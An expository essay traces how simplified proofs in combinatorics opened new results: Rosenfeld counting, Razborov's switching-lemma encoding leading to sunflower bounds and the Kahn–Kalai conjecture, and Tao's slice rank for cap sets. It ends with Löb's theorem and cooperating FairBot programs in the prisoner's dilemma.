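Rosenfeld's *Another approach to non-repetitive colorings of graphs of bounded degree* (2020) simplified the colouring proofs again by removing both the algorithm and the log. The simplest example is a path where each vertex has its own list of four permitted colours. Let C(n) be the number of nonrepetitive colourings of the first n vertices. Rosenfeld proves by induction that C(n + 1) is at least 2·C(n).

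There are 4·C(n) ways to add a colour for the next vertex. Some of them create a repetition, which must end at the new vertex. If the repeated block has length i, the last i colours match the i before them, so the first n + 1 − i colours determine the whole colouring. At most C(n + 1 − i) of the new colourings are therefore bad for this i. Because the count at least doubled at every earlier step, C(n + 1 − i) is at most C(n)/2^(i−1). Summing over i gives at most C(n)·(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2·C(n) bad colourings, which leaves at least 2·C(n) good ones.

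Others had already proved this result with the local lemma and with entropy compression. The same induction also works for general graphs, where Rosenfeld's proof takes a page and a half and requires nothing harder than summing a series, while compression proofs often need advanced methods to estimate the number of possible logs. The new argument also shows that there are exponentially many colourings, but it no longer provides an algorithm for finding one.

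The simpler proof was easier to extend. In the same paper, Rosenfeld reduced one bound for colouring vertices and edges together from about 18Δ² to about Δ². Compression could probably have given this too, but Rosenfeld also obtained a bound of 4.25Δ for a weaker version of the problem, and did not see how to adapt that proof to compression. Within about two months, Wanless and Wood turned the argument into a general theorem with applications to eight kinds of problem. One is to colour points so that no triple in a given collection is all one colour. If each point belongs to at most 100 triples, their theorem guarantees such a colouring with 20 colours, compared with 29 from the local lemma. The 2020 survey *Nonrepetitive graph colouring* already has a section on "Rosenfeld counting".

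Mathematicians could have found this argument without Moser's work. Rosenfeld notes that for sequences it is almost identical to the power series method, which Jason Bell and Teow Lim Goh used in a 2007 paper. It also resembles the 1975 induction, with a count of colourings in place of a probability. The main difference is that the 1975 proof adds requirements one at a time, whereas Rosenfeld adds a vertex together with all the requirements it completes. The old methods were therefore close to giving the better colouring bounds, but entropy compression produced them first.

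## From the switching lemma to the Kahn–Kalai conjecture: a chain of simplified proofs

About fifteen years before Moser's compression argument, Alexander Razborov used a similar argument to re-prove Johan Håstad's 1986 switching lemma, a theorem about simple logical formulas. In August 2019 four researchers adapted Razborov's encoding to a problem from 1960 about families of sets. By March 2022 their work had led to a proof of the Kahn–Kalai conjecture, which estimates how many edges a random graph needs before it is likely to have a given property.

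### The switching lemma and Razborov's encoding

A formula in disjunctive normal form, such as "(x₁ and not x₂) or (x₂ and x₃)", is an "or" of terms, where each term is an "and" of variables or their negations. Rewriting it as an "and" of clauses, where each clause is an "or", can make it much longer. The formula "(x₁ and y₁) or … or (x₁₀₀ and y₁₀₀)" has 100 terms, but rewriting it this way takes 2¹⁰⁰ clauses.

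Håstad showed that this problem nearly always disappears if the terms are short and we first fix most of the variables at random. Such a partial assignment is called a restriction. The remaining formula then usually has a shallow decision tree, a procedure that reads the values of a few variables one at a time and then outputs the formula's value. We can easily convert a shallow tree into either form, which lets us switch between them.

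Håstad used the lemma to prove that a circuit with a few alternating layers of "and" and "or" gates must be large to compute parity, meaning whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. After a random restriction, we can switch the two layers nearest the input and merge one of them with the layer above. If the circuit is small, repeating this removes the layers one by one until a shallow decision tree gives the output. But a decision tree for parity has to check every free variable, so no small circuit of this kind can compute parity.

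Håstad's proof works with conditional probabilities. Razborov's proof, from the early 1990s, counts restrictions instead. Suppose each term has at most k variables, and call a restriction bad if the formula it leaves needs a decision tree of depth at least s. Any tree for that formula then has a path of at least s questions, including the tree that asks about the free variables of the first surviving term, then those of the next, and so on. Razborov encodes a bad restriction by following such a path:

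1. Find the first term that the restriction does not make false, and set its free variables so that the term becomes true.
2. Write a note of which variables these were and what values the path gives them.
3. Give them the path's values instead, find the next term that is not yet false, and continue until s variables have been treated in this way.

The code consists of the note and a new restriction, which uses the values from step 1 and has s fewer free variables. To decode it, we find the first term that the new restriction does not make false. This must be the term from step 1, and the note shows which of its variables to change to the path's values. We can then find the next term in the same way.

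The saving arises because restrictions with fewer free variables are much rarer. If 1% of the variables are free, fixing s more reduces the number of possible restrictions by a factor of nearly 50^s. The note has at most (4k)^s possible forms, or 12^s if the terms have three variables. The share of bad restrictions is therefore at most about (12/50)^s. For s = 10 this is less than one in a million, no matter how many terms the formula has.

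The counting proof was easy to adapt. Beame's *A Switching Lemma Primer* (1994) used simple counting to re-prove several switching lemmas and prove a new one about matchings. Thapen's *Notes on switching lemmas* (2022) still starts from Beame's version of Razborov's proof. Lance Fortnow restated Razborov's proof in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, and later did the same with Moser's.

### Sunflowers

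A sunflower is a collection of sets in which every two sets have exactly the same elements in common. These common elements form the core, and the rest of each set is a petal. For example, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5} and {1, 6, 7} form a sunflower with core {1} and petals {2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6, 7}. If we change the last set to {1, 2, 7}, the sets no longer form a sunflower, because the first and last now share 2 as well. Disjoint sets also form a sunflower, with an empty core.

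In 1960 Paul Erdős and Richard Rado proved that any family of more than k!·(w − 1)^k sets, each with k elements, contains a sunflower with w petals. *The Story of Sunflowers* (Rao, 2025) retells their short proof. For sets of three elements and three petals the limit is 48, so suppose we have 49 sets. If three of them are pairwise disjoint, they form a sunflower. Otherwise, we can choose one or two disjoint sets so that every other set shares an element with at least one of them. The chosen sets have at most six elements in total, so some element, say 1, lies in at least nine of the 49 sets.

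Removing 1 from those nine sets leaves nine different pairs. Again, either three of the pairs are disjoint or some element, say 2, lies in at least three of them. Removing 2 from three such pairs leaves three different single elements, which are disjoint. Putting 1 and 2 back gives a sunflower with core {1, 2}.

Erdős and Rado also found a family of (w − 1)^k sets with no such sunflower. They divided the elements into k groups of w − 1 and took every set that has one element from each group. Since each group has only w − 1 elements, any w of these sets must include two that share an element in that group. If the w sets formed a sunflower, all of them would contain that element. This would be true in every group, so the w sets would all be the same.

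Erdős and Rado conjectured that the true limit is at most C^k, where C depends only on w. Their bound is far higher, because k! grows roughly like (k/e)^k. In 1997 Alexandr Kostochka slightly improved their bound for three petals.

### Spread families

In August 2019, Alweiss, Lovett and colleagues made the first large improvement in *Improved bounds for the sunflower lemma*, reducing the bound to (Cw³ · log k · log log k)^k, where C is a constant. Their proof depends on a condition called spreadness. A family is r-spread if at most 1/r of its sets contain any given element, at most 1/r² contain any given pair, and so on. In a 10-spread family, no element lies in more than 10% of the sets and no pair in more than 1%.

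If a family of at least r^k sets is not r-spread, some group of elements lies in too many of them. We can keep only the sets that contain this group, remove the group from each, and start again with these smaller sets, much as Erdős and Rado did with single elements. We therefore only need to consider spread families.

Alweiss and colleagues look for w disjoint sets in an r-spread family, since disjoint sets form a sunflower with an empty core. They colour the elements at random with w colours and show that, if r is large enough, each colour very probably includes all the elements of some set in the family. Sets of different colours are disjoint because each element has only one colour.

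To prove that a random collection of elements W probably contains a whole set, they choose it in small portions. After each portion, they try to replace each set S by a smaller one. They look for some S′ in the family whose elements outside W all belong to S and number at most, say, 90% of k. If there is no such S′, the pair (W, S) is bad. Bad pairs are rare because four pieces of information describe each of them briefly:

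- the union of W and S;
- the overlap between S and the first set of the family that lies inside this union;
- which set S is, among those that contain the overlap;
- which elements of S belong to W.

The saving comes from the third item. The overlap in a bad pair is large, and few sets in a spread family contain a given large overlap, so identifying S takes little information. Alweiss and colleagues write that Razborov's proof of the switching lemma inspired this encoding. The connection is easier to see if we treat the family as a formula without negations whose terms are the sets. Choosing W then makes some variables true, and the replacement step shortens the terms.

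This method cannot avoid a factor of about log k. Suppose the elements form 1,024 groups of five, and the family consists of all sets with one element from each group. The family is 5-spread, but a random half of the elements almost certainly misses some group and so contains no set of the family. With groups of 20, a random half contains a set of the family about 99.9% of the time. The example does not contradict the sunflower conjecture, because even with groups of five the family has five disjoint sets.

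### Rao's shorter proof

Rao's eight-page *Coding for Sunflowers* (September 2019) gave a cleaner proof based on Claude Shannon's theorem that no code can describe a random object in fewer bits on average than its entropy. An editorial introduction in *Discrete Analysis* (2020) describes the paper's main purpose as giving a shorter and cleaner proof.

Rao's paper also contains a better bound, which did not come from the simplification alone. His first version improved only some of the parameters. In October another group refined the encoding of Alweiss and colleagues, and Rao combined this refinement with his own proof to get (Cw · log(wk))^k. Tolson Bell, Suchakree Chueluecha and Lutz Warnke then reduced this to (Cw · log k)^k in *Note on Sunflowers* (2020), a three-page paper from an undergraduate research programme. For sets of a million elements, ignoring constant factors, the number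 raised to the power k had fallen from about 370,000 to about 20.

The new bounds were soon useful for circuits too. Alweiss and colleagues had proved theirs for *robust sunflowers*, families in which a random set of elements, together with the core, probably contains a whole set of the family. Benjamin Rossman had begun studying robust sunflowers for use in complexity theory. Rao explains how Bruno Cavalar and colleagues used them to show that circuits without negations need exponentially many gates to decide whether a graph has a perfect matching. *Derandomized Sunflowers and Radical Lower Bounds* (2026) extends the method to sets chosen with less randomness.

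### Thresholds and perfect matchings

Suppose we connect each pair of n vertices by an edge independently with probability p. Some properties can only become more likely as p grows, because adding edges cannot destroy them. One example is having a perfect matching, a set of edges that pairs off all the vertices. The threshold of such a property is the value of p at which it has probability 1/2.

For n = 1,000, the expected number of perfect matchings rises above 1/2 when p is about e/n, or 0.0027. At p = 0.004 it is already about 10⁸⁴. But the graph then has on average about 18 vertices with no edges, and even one of them makes a perfect matching impossible. The huge average comes from rare graphs with enormous numbers of matchings. Isolated vertices become unlikely only around p = (ln n)/n, or 0.0069, which is roughly the threshold.

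Expected counts give a lower bound on the threshold. If every graph with the property contains at least one edge set from some list, and the expected number of listed sets in the random graph is at most 1/2, then the property has probability at most 1/2. The *expectation threshold*, q, is the largest p for which such a list exists. For perfect matchings, q is about 1/n, as Rao (2023) notes in *Sunflowers*, while the true threshold is about (log n)/n.

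Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai conjectured in 2006 that the gap is never much larger than this. For any finite set of N elements and any property that adding elements cannot destroy, the threshold would be at most a constant times q · log N. They thought it was probably "more sensible to conjecture that it is not true".

Michel Talagrand later proposed an easier version, in which the sets on the list can have fractional weights. For weighted lists, linear programming duality shows that if no list works much beyond some value p, there is a random set that has the property and is spread, meaning that it contains any m given elements with probability at most (2p)^m. For example, a random perfect matching of 1,000 vertices is spread, since it contains a given edge with probability 1/999 and two given disjoint edges with probability 1/(999 · 997).

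Spreadness was thus already part of this problem when Alweiss and colleagues showed how to use it. Their lemma, as stated, was too weak to apply directly. For perfect matchings, it gives an upper bound on the threshold of about √(log n · log log n / n), which is much larger than (log n)/n.

In *Thresholds versus fractional expectation-thresholds* (October 2019), Frankston, Kahn and colleagues strengthened the lemma and proved Talagrand's version of the Kahn–Kalai conjecture. When identifying S from its overlap, they counted only sets that also lie inside the union of W and S. There are usually far fewer of these, and they separately treated the exceptions, which they called pathological.

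Two earlier results follow easily from the theorem. Anders Johansson, Kahn and Van Vu found the threshold for perfect matchings in hypergraphs in 2008, solving a problem from about 1980, and Richard Montgomery found the threshold for certain spanning trees. Frankston and colleagues describe both original proofs as difficult and specific to their problems. They also obtained new thresholds for graphs of bounded degree.

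### The proof of the Kahn–Kalai conjecture

The original conjecture uses unweighted lists, for which duality does not supply a spread distribution. The most promising route seemed to be proving another conjecture of Talagrand, that the weighted and unweighted expectation thresholds differ by at most a constant factor. *A Proof of the Kahn-Kalai Conjecture* (Park and Pham, 2022) instead proves the original conjecture directly, without using spreadness, in nine journal pages.

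For perfect matchings, let p be slightly above q, and let W be a random set containing a share Lp of all possible edges, where L is a large constant. For each perfect matching S, we choose a perfect matching that uses only edges from W and S and has as few edges outside W as possible. Those outside edges form the *minimum fragment* T, which we would still have to add to W to get a perfect matching.

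Let ℓ be the number of edges in a perfect matching. Fragments with at least 0.9ℓ edges go on a list. The smaller ones replace the matchings in the next round, with a new random W and a smaller ℓ.

The main step is to show that the large fragments add almost nothing to the expected number of listed sets. Suppose T has m edges, and let Z be the union of W and T. We choose a perfect matching inside Z by a fixed rule that depends only on Z. This matching must contain T, because otherwise it would have fewer edges outside W than T has. So once we know Z, T is a subset of a known matching, which leaves at most 2^ℓ possibilities for T.

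There are at most (Lp)^(−m) times as many possible unions Z as possible sets W. Each fragment of m edges contributes p^m to the expected number, so the powers of p cancel and the average contribution is at most 2^ℓ/L^m. With 1,000 vertices, ℓ is 500, so for m = 450 and L = 4 the contribution is at most 2^(−400).

After about log ℓ rounds, either some fragment has shrunk to the empty set and the edges chosen so far contain a perfect matching, or every perfect matching contains a fragment from the list. In the second case, since p is above q, the expected number of listed sets would have to exceed 1/2, which is very unlikely because the fragments contribute so little. A random set with a share of about Lp · log ℓ of the edges therefore almost certainly contains a perfect matching.

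The same argument works for every property the conjecture covers. It gives a slightly stronger bound, with log N replaced by log ℓ, where ℓ is the size of the largest minimal set with the property.

The crucial change from the 2019 encoding is to start from the union of W and T instead of W and S. Park and Pham point out that this also removes the pathological cases from the proof by Frankston and colleagues. The same idea simplified the proof and led to a stronger theorem.

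### Credits and dates

| Date | Paper | Methods it credits |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Alweiss and colleagues | Razborov's proof of the switching lemma |
| September 2019, revised February 2020 | Rao | Alweiss and colleagues, Frankston and colleagues |
| October 2019 | Frankston and colleagues | Alweiss and colleagues |
| March 2022 | Park and Pham | Alweiss and colleagues, Frankston and colleagues |

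These credits support a direct line from Razborov's proof to the Kahn–Kalai conjecture, but Rao's simplification seems to be a side branch. Frankston and colleagues mention neither Razborov nor Rao when they introduce their approach. Park and Pham trace the lemma of Alweiss and colleagues back to Razborov, but do not mention Rao in their introduction or proof. Rao cites Razborov only for a 1985 paper on circuits. Readers may still have learned from Rao's version without citing it.

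Håstad's original proof would probably have been a poor starting point for the sunflower bound, because the 2019 encoding is the same kind of counting argument as Razborov's. Rao's proof and one that Terence Tao published in July 2020 use entropy instead, but both came after the encoding had shown that the bound was true.

Razborov's idea was about 25 years old when researchers applied it to sunflowers. A proof of Talagrand's version of the conjecture followed two months later, and a proof of the full conjecture came 29 months after that. The first of these proofs probably came so quickly because Talagrand had already reduced his version to a question about spread distributions.

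### Later simplifications and open conjectures

The proof of the Kahn–Kalai conjecture has become shorter. In September 2022, Rao published a counting argument, less than two pages long, that proves both the sunflower bound and the Kahn–Kalai conjecture. A month later, Tolson Bell's *The Park–Pham Theorem with Optimal Convergence Rate* (2022) improved the dependence on the permitted probability of failure. In *A short proof of Kahn-Kalai conjecture*, Tran and Vu (2023) used induction to shorten the main part of the proof to about one page. They also found that the constant can be about 3.998 when ℓ is large.

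Bryan Park and Jan Vondrák's *A simple proof of the non-uniform Kahn-Kalai conjecture* (2023) allows each element to have its own probability, and *Non-uniform Kahn-Kalai, spread, variants, and applications* (2026) studies further variants. So far these shorter proofs have brought better constants and more general statements, but no result as significant as the original theorem. *When do the Kahn-Kalai Bounds Provide Nontrivial Information?* (2024) shows that the theorem's upper bound is sometimes no better than the obvious bound that a threshold is less than 1.

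The new proof did not imply Talagrand's conjecture about weighted and unweighted lists. Fischer and Person (2025) continued work on the conjecture in *Further remarks on fractional vs. expectation thresholds*, and *Fractional Vs. Expectation Thresholds* (2025) treats a special case with random weights.

Kahn and Kalai also made a "second" conjecture, about when a random graph contains a copy of a given graph. It replaces the best possible list with the expected numbers of copies of the graph and its subgraphs, which are easier to calculate. Dubroff, Kahn and Park studied this conjecture in *On the "second" Kahn–Kalai Conjecture* (August 2025), and in October Dubroff and colleagues studied cliques, cycles and trees. *Thresholds vs. expectation thresholds for non-spanning graphs* and *Fractional expectation thresholds and the "second" Kahn-Kalai conjecture* followed in 2026.

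The sunflower conjecture of Erdős and Rado is still open even for three petals. Bucić, He and Lee (2026), in *Proof of the Erdős-Szemerédi sunflower conjecture*, used polynomials to prove a weaker relative of it, and they give (Cw · log k)^k as the current record for the original problem. *Erdős Rado Sunflower Theorem for Shifted Families* (2026) and *Bounded VC-dimension implies the Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture* (2026) prove the conjecture for restricted families. Even small cases are hard. For sets of three elements and four petals, Wood (2026), in *The Largest Ground Set for Sunflower-Free Systems*, lowered the 1960 bound from 162 to 130. Removing the last factor of log k in general will take an idea beyond robust sunflowers, because Alweiss and colleagues showed that their bound for those is nearly optimal.

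## Cap sets: how rewriting a short proof produced slice rank

The polynomial method that Bucić and colleagues used on sunflowers in 2026 comes from work on another problem, which many people know from the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards shows one, two or three copies of a symbol, in one of three shapes, three colours and three shadings. Three cards form a "set" if, in each of the four features, they are all alike or all different. If we write each card as four digits, one for each feature and each 0, 1 or 2, three different cards form a set exactly when the digits in every position add up to a multiple of 3, as with 0120, 1122 and 2121.

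A *cap set* is a collection of strings of n such digits in which no three different strings form a set. With four digits the largest cap set has 20 members, so any 21 cards contain a set. The cap set problem is to determine how fast the size of the largest cap set grows with n.

The strings made only of 0s and 1s form a cap set, so the maximum size is at least 2^n, and it cannot exceed 3^n, the number of all strings. In 2004 Yves Edel raised the lower bound to about 2.2174^n by combining smaller cap sets. Upper bounds improved much less. In 1995 Roy Meshulam adapted Roth's Fourier argument for three-term progressions and obtained a bound of 2·3^n/n. Michael Bateman and Nets Katz lowered the bound only slightly in 2012, to a constant times 3^n/n^(1+ε) for some small ε. Neither bound excluded growth like 2.999^n, and experts disagreed on whether such growth was possible.

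### A three-page proof

*Progression-free sets in Z_4^n are exponentially small* (Croot, Lev and Pach, 5 May 2016) solved a related problem for strings of n digits from 0 to 3, with arithmetic modulo 4. It showed that a collection with no three-term progression contains at most about 3.61^n of the 4^n strings.

Their argument uses the rank of a table, which is the smallest number of products f(a)g(b) that add up to it. A table with zeros everywhere off the diagonal has rank equal to the number of its nonzero entries. If P is a polynomial of degree at most d, each term in the expansion of P(a − b) is a monomial in a times a monomial in b, and at least one of the two has degree at most d/2. There are relatively few such monomials, so the table of values P(a − b) has low rank.

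Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt independently adapted this to cap sets within ten days, according to Georgia Tech's *Professor Makes Breakthrough in Cap Set Problem*. Their joint paper, *On large subsets of F_q^n with no three-term arithmetic progression* (2016), gives the following proof. Let A be a cap set, and let m(d) be the number of monomials in n variables with exponents 0, 1 or 2 and total degree at most d.

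1. Consider the polynomials of degree at most d that are zero at every point outside −A, the set of negatives of members of A. This imposes 3^n − |A| conditions on m(d) coefficients, so one of these polynomials, P, is nonzero at no fewer than m(d) − 3^n + |A| points.
2. If a and b are different members of A, then a + b is not in −A, because otherwise a, b and some member of A would form a set. So P(a + b) = 0, and the table of values P(a + b) is diagonal.
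3. The table has rank at most 2m(d/2), so P is nonzero at no more than 2m(d/2) points.
4. Comparing steps 1 and 3 gives |A| ≤ 2m(d/2) + 3^n − m(d). For d = 4n/3 this is at most 3m(2n/3), which is below 2.756^n for large n.

For n = 1,000, Meshulam's bound allows a cap set to contain up to 0.2% of all strings, while the new bound allows fewer than one in 10³⁶.

### Tao's symmetric version

In this proof, two of the three points label the rows and columns of a table, and the third enters only through the choice of P. Tao's blog post *A symmetric formulation of the Croot-Lev-Pach-Ellenberg-Gijswijt capset bound* (18 May 2016) treats all three points alike. He called it a slight reformulation and claimed no new theorem.

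Tao used a three-dimensional array whose entry F(x, y, z) is 1 if x + y + z is zero modulo 3 in every position, and 0 otherwise. If x, y and z all come from a cap set A, then F is 1 exactly when x = y = z, so the array restricted to A is a cube with |A| ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

He then needed a suitable definition of rank for such arrays. An array is a slice if it is a function of one variable times a function of the other two, so it has the form f(x)g(y, z), f(y)g(x, z) or f(z)g(x, y). The *slice rank* of an array is the smallest number of slices that add up to it.

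A diagonal cube with two ones, at (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), has slice rank 2. If it were a single slice f(x)g(y, z), then f(0) and g(1, 1) would both be nonzero. The entry at (0, 1, 1) would then be nonzero too, but it is 0. The same reasoning excludes the other two types of slice.

In general, a diagonal cube with |A| ones has slice rank |A|. Suppose fewer than |A| slices add up to it, and s of them have the form f(z)g(x, y). We choose weights h(z) such that the sum of f(z)h(z) over A is zero for each of these s functions f. These are s linear conditions, so we can make at least |A| − s of the weights nonzero. We then multiply the cube by h(z) and sum over z. The s slices disappear, and the others, of which there are fewer than |A| − s, each become a product of a function of x and a function of y. Their sum therefore has rank less than |A| − s. But the cube has become a diagonal table with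 at least |A| − s nonzero entries, so its rank is at least |A| − s, which is a contradiction.

The other half of the proof shows that F has low slice rank. Modulo 3, the square of any nonzero number is 1, so F is the product over all positions i of

1 − (xᵢ + yᵢ + zᵢ)².

This polynomial has degree 2n. Each term in its expansion is a monomial in x times one in y times one in z, so at least one of the three has degree at most 2n/3. Collecting the terms that share such a low-degree monomial gives one slice. If N is the number of monomials of degree at most 2n/3, there are at most 3N slices, so |A| ≤ 3N. Ellenberg and Gijswijt had the same bound, since N is m(2n/3).

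For any t between 0 and 1, each monomial counted in N contributes at least t^(2n/3) to the expansion of (1 + t + t²)^n, so N is at most ((1 + t + t²)/t^(2/3))^n. This bound is smallest at t ≈ 0.593, which gives 2.7551^n.

### The smallest case by hand

For n = 1 the strings are single digits. Modulo 3, −2 equals 1, so

1 − (x + y + z)² = 1 − x² − y² − z² + xy + yz + zx.

Every term lacks at least one of the variables. The terms without x, 1 − y² − z² + yz, form one slice with f(x) = 1. Of the remaining terms, −x² + zx lacks y and xy lacks z, so each forms another slice. Three slices mean that a cap set has at most three members. This bound is trivial because there are only three digits, and the true maximum is 2 because 0, 1 and 2 form a set. The method becomes useful only when there are more positions.

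| Digits n | All strings | Bound 3N | Largest cap set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 27 | 30 | 9 |
| 4 | 81 | 45 | 20 |
| 5 | 243 | 153 | 45 |
| 6 | 729 | 504 | 112 |

The bound first improves on the trivial one at n = 4, the dimension of the card game, where it is still more than twice the true value.

### Sunflower-free families

Eric Naslund and Will Sawin soon applied slice rank to families of subsets of an n-element set that contain no sunflower with three petals. Three different sets form a sunflower exactly when no element lies in exactly two of them. If we write sets as strings of 0s and 1s, the product over all positions of

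2 − xᵢ − yᵢ − zᵢ

is zero exactly when some element lies in two of the three sets. Suppose all the sets in the family have the same size. Then the product is also zero when two of the three sets coincide and the third differs, because the repeated set has an element that the third lacks. On a sunflower-free family the array is therefore diagonal, and its slice rank is the number of sets.

The product has degree n, so in each term at least one of the three monomials has degree at most n/3. Counting these monomials, and allowing for the n + 1 possible set sizes, shows that the family has at most about 1.89^n sets, out of 2^n possible sets.

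Noga Alon, Amir Shpilka and Christopher Umans had already shown that an exponential bound for cap sets would imply one for these families. So the original cap set proof already gave a bound with some base below 2. Slice rank gave a direct proof, with a base of 1.89.

No exponential bound was known for more than three petals until 2026. Bucić and colleagues asked the AI model ChatGPT 6 Astra Pro to generalise Naslund and Sawin's argument for strings over larger alphabets, and it found a proof using slice rank. They rewrote the proof in terms of polynomials because it used no deep property of slice rank and they thought more readers would follow it that way. They also explain why going through larger alphabets helps. Karingula and Lovett proved that, for four or more petals, any array that directly encodes sunflowers among all subsets has the largest possible slice rank, so it gives no useful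 bound.

### Matrix multiplication and other ranks

Many fast algorithms for matrix multiplication come from transforming copies of a simpler array into the array that represents multiplication. These transformations cannot increase slice rank, and the multiplication array has the highest slice rank possible for its size, so a starting array with low slice rank limits how fast the resulting algorithm can be.

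In *Limits on the Universal Method for Matrix Multiplication*, Alman (2021) used slice rank to prove limits on a method that generalises all the approaches to fast matrix multiplication known at the time. The schoolbook algorithm takes about n³ steps to multiply two n by n matrices, so its exponent is 3. Alman showed that the universal method cannot bring the exponent below about 2.168 using the Coppersmith–Winograd arrays, which the record algorithms relied on.

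Jonah Blasiak and six colleagues had ruled out one narrower approach in 2016 and also named slice rank. They needed a version of the cap set bound in which x, y and z come from three different sets. Tao's proof covers this version without change, but so does the original proof. In the original, one can choose P to vanish outside the negatives of the third set and label the rows and columns with the other two. *Improved explicit upper bounds for the Cap Set Problem* (2021) also notes that Ellenberg and Gijswijt's bound holds for this version.

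Mathematicians now also study slice rank itself. Gowers (2021), in *The slice rank of a direct sum*, generalised Tao's diagonal lemma by proving that the slice rank of an array made of two separate blocks is the sum of the blocks' slice ranks. *Slice rank and analytic rank for trilinear forms* relates slice rank to analytic rank, another measure of complexity. An article from the Oxford Mathematical Institute describes slice rank as the first of several new algebraic notions of rank for such arrays in the past decade.

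### Would the original wording have led there?

There is a good case that it would. When Rob Lewis and colleagues checked the cap set proof in Lean in 2019, they used the original version. Lewis, replying to Kevin Buzzard (2019), quoted their paper's remark that Tao's version is arguably more natural but "the underlying arguments are essentially the same." One can also remove slice rank from the sunflower proof by choosing the weights h(z) first, then working with ordinary tables, as in the proof of the diagonal lemma.

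The original proof evaluates a polynomial at a + b, and the sunflower condition has no such sum. Someone starting from Ellenberg and Gijswijt's paper would have had to notice that the sum wasn't needed, which is most of what Tao did. Alman's result needs the definition of slice rank even more, because it concerns arrays that don't come with a polynomial. The original proof would probably have led to the early results on matrix multiplication, and perhaps to the sunflower bound after some delay, but the later theory of ranks depends on the definition. We can't directly test what the original proof would have led to on its own, because it was less than two weeks old when Tao rewrote it.

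The definition also let mathematicians study the method's limits. In a second post later in 2016, Tao and Sawin calculated that the slice rank of the cap set array grows like 2.755^n, so counting slices more carefully cannot improve the base. They also showed that for progressions of eight or more terms, no choice of array gives a better bound than the trivial one.

### Who received the credit

The people who first proved the theorem got the credit for it. Ellenberg and Gijswijt's paper appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics* in January 2017, in the same issue as Croot, Lev and Pach's. Ellenberg and Gijswijt thanked Tao for useful discussions but kept the asymmetric proof.

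Tao received his credit through citations of a blog post and through teaching. *Lecture 20: Roth's Theorem III*, from an MIT course, presents his version instead of the original, although the lecturer also recommends the original paper. In an abstract for a talk at the University of Pennsylvania, Ellenberg called Tao's idea about rank "beautiful and currently very influential". But Tao was already famous, and a less well-known author might have received less recognition for a blog post with no new theorem.

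### The bounds in 2026

Recent progress has been on the lower bound and has not used slice rank. Fred Tyrrell extended Edel's construction, raising the base from 2.2174 to 2.2180. Two AI-assisted searches, FunSearch and *X-evolve* (2025), then raised it to 2.2202 and 2.2203. These records all came from extending finite constructions to higher dimensions. Hametner and Tyrrell (2026), in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, proved that just multiplying copies of one cap set can never give the best growth rate. Their method would improve the record only in the 452nd decimal place.

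In November, Lu's *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (2026) raised the base to 2.2292. The construction starts from 352 subsets of a 14-element set, no three of which form a sunflower, so sunflower-free families now help build cap sets as well.

The base of the upper bound is still 2.7551. The only improvement, made in 2021, is a factor of √n. Timothy Gowers predicted in 2016 that further progress would probably be incremental, and for the upper bound he has been right so far. Robert Kleinberg, Sawin and David Speyer found examples with three different sets that essentially reach 2.7551^n. Any proof of a smaller base must therefore use the fact that x, y and z all come from the same set.

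## Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma in the theory of cooperating programs

Some alignment theorists study how AI systems could cooperate if they could read each other's code. In the standard model, simple programs cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. In 2023, a lemma by James Payor, which has a six-step proof, provided another way to get the same kind of cooperation. Payor's lemma is a different theorem, not a new proof of Löb's, but we can still ask what the simpler argument made possible.

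### Programs that read each other's code

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 points and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore earns a player one more point than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 point each instead of 2.

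Now suppose the players are programs, and each receives the other's source code before it chooses. A program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. No opponent could exploit it, but it would defect against a copy of itself that had one extra space in the code. A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy the result, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. One remedy is to cooperate with a small probability, such as 1%, and simulate the opponent otherwise. The loop then ends after about 100 simulations on average, and both programs cooperate.

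In 2014 researchers connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, studied programs that look for proofs instead. Their program FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. PA is the standard system of axioms for the whole numbers, and it can express statements about programs and proofs by coding them as numbers. As long as PA proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only when the opponent does too.

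Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection when two FairBots meet. This is not obvious, since mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. Each FairBot could defect because it cannot rule out that the other will, which *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) calls a "circle of suspicion".

### Löb's theorem and two FairBots

Logicians write □x for the statement "PA proves x". This is itself a statement of arithmetic, so PA can prove things about it. Three rules hold:

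- **Necessitation:** if PA proves x, then PA proves □x. PA can check any particular proof by calculation.
- **Distributivity:** PA proves that □(x → y) and □x together imply □y. Joining the two proofs gives a proof of y.
- **Internal necessitation:** PA proves □x → □□x. This is necessitation as a theorem inside PA.

PA does not prove □x → x for every x, even though the formula only means that if PA proves x, then x is true. When x is "0 = 1", the formula means that PA is consistent, and Gödel showed that PA cannot prove this unless it is inconsistent. Löb's theorem generalizes this result by showing that if PA proves □x → x, then PA proves x.

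The proof needs an auxiliary sentence ψ that is equivalent to □ψ → x, or in words, "if this sentence is provable, then x". Gödel's version of the diagonal argument supplies one for any x. Assuming that PA proves □x → x, it also proves each of these:

1. □ψ → □(□ψ → x), by necessitation and distributivity from the definition of ψ.
2. □ψ → (□□ψ → □x), by distributivity.
3. □ψ → □□ψ, by internal necessitation.
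4. □ψ → □x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □ψ → x, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. ψ, because line 5 is exactly what ψ asserts.
7. □ψ, by necessitation.
8. x, from lines 5 and 7.

For two FairBots, let A mean that the first cooperates and B that the second does. Their code gives A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. Let x be "A and B". If PA proves x, it proves both A and B, so each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates. PA can verify this from the code, so it proves □x → x. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves x, so both FairBots cooperate. The two programs can be written quite differently, as long as both follow the FairBot rule.

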